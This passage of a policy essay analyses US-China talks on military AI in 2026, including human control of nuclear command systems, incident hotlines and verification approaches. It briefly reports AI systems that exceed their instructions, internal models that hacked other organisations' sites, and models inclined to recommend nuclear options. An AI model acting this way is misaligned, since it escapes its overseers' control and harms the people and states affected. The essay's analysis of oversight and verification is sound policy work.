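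Timing is a bigger weakness. An intruder can spend months inside an electricity company's network without breaking a ban on causing power cuts. Negotiators could forbid the intrusion too, but that would rule out a great deal of spying, which is why Lin doubted that states would accept limits on tools. A ban on attacks therefore leaves both sides free to prepare them, and the victim may learn of a violation only when the power fails. Such late detection falls well short of Nitze's standard of detection in time to respond.

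### Nuclear command systems and human control

An AI system might also attack without anyone ordering it to. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes two sets of proposals for this case, one from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and one from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed their ideas.

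Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command, control and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might have minutes to decide whether the attack was intentional. Jiang proposes red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

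Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different degrees of automation. One army might require an officer to approve every strike. Another might have an officer approve a campaign on Monday and let software choose the targets until Friday. Both could say a human was in control. Even the stricter rule can become a formality, since an officer who must approve 200 strikes an hour has 18 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

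A shared definition would settle what counts as a breach, but it wouldn't make a breach much easier to detect. A country that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network can't see whether an officer or a program ordered the attack. If an officer did, the attack complies with Sisson's rule, although the victim would probably find it more alarming than an accident. Forbidding all attacks on these systems would be simpler, because any attack would then be a breach, whether a person or a program ordered it. But states may want to keep the option of attacking these systems in a war.

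The one precedent dates from November 2024, when President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes the year of diplomacy this took. Neither state can inspect the other's launch procedures to confirm compliance, but neither is likely to want a machine making that decision anyway. A rule can survive without verification when neither side wants to do what it forbids, though such a rule probably changes little.

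It also leaves out the advice the human receives. In an article for War on the Rocks (2026), Lonergan cites research in which some language models were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises, and mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026. If a president had acted on that report, a human would still have made the decision.

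Nobody can say with much confidence which of these dangers deserves a rule first. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, quotes Sisson's admission that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI-powered military crisis is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats human oversight as essential until states have defined which capabilities to prohibit, and also proposes monitoring only the computation used for military AI. That would bring back a unit of measurement for the treaty, and inspectors would have to separate military jobs from civilian ones run on the same chips.

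### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After President Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. The September agreements that followed exist as two separate texts. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which is almost the same. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". China's list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

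Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced much less definite results. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint commitment, and does not mention a rule for military AI.

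The next day Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails". Nobody has announced what these would contain or when negotiations would start, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Also on 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

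*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) quotes two versions of the rule from Bessent. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first version but might comply with the second if a general had launched the battle. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

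| Commitment | Where it appears | What would be a breach | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Both September texts | Refusing to meet | Anyone |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both September texts | Hiding an incident, though neither text defines one | The other side, if it hears of the incident another way |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | China's September list, as a plan | Unclear until the militaries sign it | Both militaries |
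| AI under human control | China's accounts, as Xi's position | Undefined | Nobody, without a definition |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks | Undefined | Nobody, without a definition |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remarks | Depends on which version applies | Mainly the offending state's own staff |

### Hotlines and warnings

Lonergan classes the September steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid a war neither wants. Lonergan does not consider them arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

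The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement to reduce the risk of crises at sea, and in 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks. In 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

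A state can easily abandon measures like these. Lonergan thinks a departure from agreed habits could at least serve as an early warning, but the Vienna Document is not an encouraging example. In 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces.

The new AI channel is meant to let either side alert the other to serious incidents. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

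Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline because automated attacks and defences could escalate faster than people can intervene, but its usefulness could depend on who staffs it. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A government that has only minutes to judge an attack will have decided long before then. The hotline would need staff with the authority to confirm basic facts without waiting for their leaders.

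The caller also has to be believable. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Suppose such a model had broken into a Chinese government network, and Beijing thought there was a 50 percent chance it was an accident. An American call saying it was an accident should hardly change that estimate, because an attacker would say the same.

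Records of what the model did would be more persuasive. If an honest government could always supply them, and an attacker could forge them convincingly one time in five, supplying them would raise the probability that the incident was an accident from 50 percent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 percent. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. A government might still refuse to send them, since they could reveal how its best model works.

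Governments could also warn each other before anything goes wrong, for example by declaring large training runs in advance, as in Daley's proposal. But such a rule would again need a FLOP threshold to define "large".

### Security threats and technological competition

Even a modest dialogue needs an agreed subject. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes two conditions from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, that many observers read as a signal of Beijing's terms for the September talks. One is that the two sides distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The other is that the United States first show that any rules would bind its own companies equally, including through third-party audits.

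The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) attributes this to Beijing's fear that Washington will use safety talks to hold China back, as Beijing believes it has used export controls. In a July speech, Xi called for human control of AI and opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

The distinction is reasonable, but many disputed cases fall on both sides of it. A Chinese open-weight model that is good at hacking helps criminals and also takes customers from American companies. Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers use them, and said in the same interview that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and a Chinese official could fairly ask which of the two purposes that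 served.

An autonomous attack on a nuclear command system is clearly a security threat, and banning it would cost neither country any sales. A cap on training computation would reduce the risk of disaster, but it would also lock competing companies into their current positions. This helps explain why rules on use come up first in the talks. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition of a genuine threat and widening it later.

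### Turning goals into claims that someone can check

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the non-profit Safe AI Forum. They examine how the United States and China could verify shared commitments on AI safety, including how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

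Existing work seems to fit all three. METR's researchers inside Anthropic provide a form of oversight, FlashProve produces mathematical proofs, and power sensors and network taps are part of a data centre's infrastructure. The table applies the idea to three goals from the talks, using invented claims.

| Goal | A claim that someone could check | Likely approach | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
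| Developers test models before release | Evaluators from both countries ran an agreed set of hacking tasks on this model in March | Oversight | Whether the developer has a stronger model that it kept back |
| Humans control attacks | An officer's digital signature came before every attack order in this log | Proof | Whether the log is complete and the officer had time to think |
| Governments report serious incidents | No model in this training cluster reached outside computers in March | Infrastructure | What happened in clusters that nobody declared |

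Each claim is narrower than the goal it came from, so a state could satisfy the claim and still defeat that goal. The second claim is the least realistic, because no army is likely to show its attack orders to a rival. The first and third claims concern developers and data centres, where companies have already tried some of the methods. Human control of weapons, the most prominent subject in November, may therefore be the hardest of the three to verify.

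Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing, as well as collaboration with governments and industry. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust.

Claims like these also need an outside check. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that the United States had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight, and the Center for American Progress considers self-policing inadequate after the July incidents.

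### A foundation for limits or a substitute

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, defends an approach of small steps called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two would share some methods for testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and learn how seriously the other takes the risks. Sheehan regards binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that the approach "might well prove insufficient".

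Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts the same framework and rules out bargaining, so neither side would restrain its AI only because the other did. This protects the talks from disputes over chips, but it also leaves out the exchange a treaty limit depends on. A state normally accepts a cap because its rival accepts one too. Years of parallel work could make both countries' models safer without bringing them closer to that exchange.

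Lonergan also warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Leaders could point to a hotline and a yearly meeting as evidence that they were dealing with AI. The outcome can be roughly compared with the five results that the Center for American Progress had proposed for September. The governments agreed on the emergency channel and partly met the Center's request for a regular working group by setting a date for another exchange. Neither government's passage on AI defined a genuine threat or promised to publish safety research, and the leaders issued no joint statement on loss of control.

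A small step such as a hotline can take the place of a cap on training only if states could otherwise have agreed to the cap, and there is little sign that they could. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause".

Delay still makes verification harder. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts a process of at least one to two years, leading to a layered arrangement instead of a single treaty. Meanwhile, better training methods would keep shrinking the hidden sites that inspectors have to find.

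Steps that produce a tested verification method are more useful for a later limit. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests before governments had agreed on a ban. A hotline may work well, but it measures nothing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once leaders want to. IFP, an American policy institute, similarly wants the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. A joint trial at one data centre would fit that advice without obliging either country to limit anything.

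Such a trial needs institutions that can run it. The United States divides AI security policy among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. China's Foreign Ministry has assigned AI to its arms control department, but the Asia Society finds that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. If American evaluators brought a set of hacking tests to the next meeting, it isn't clear which Chinese agency could agree to run them.
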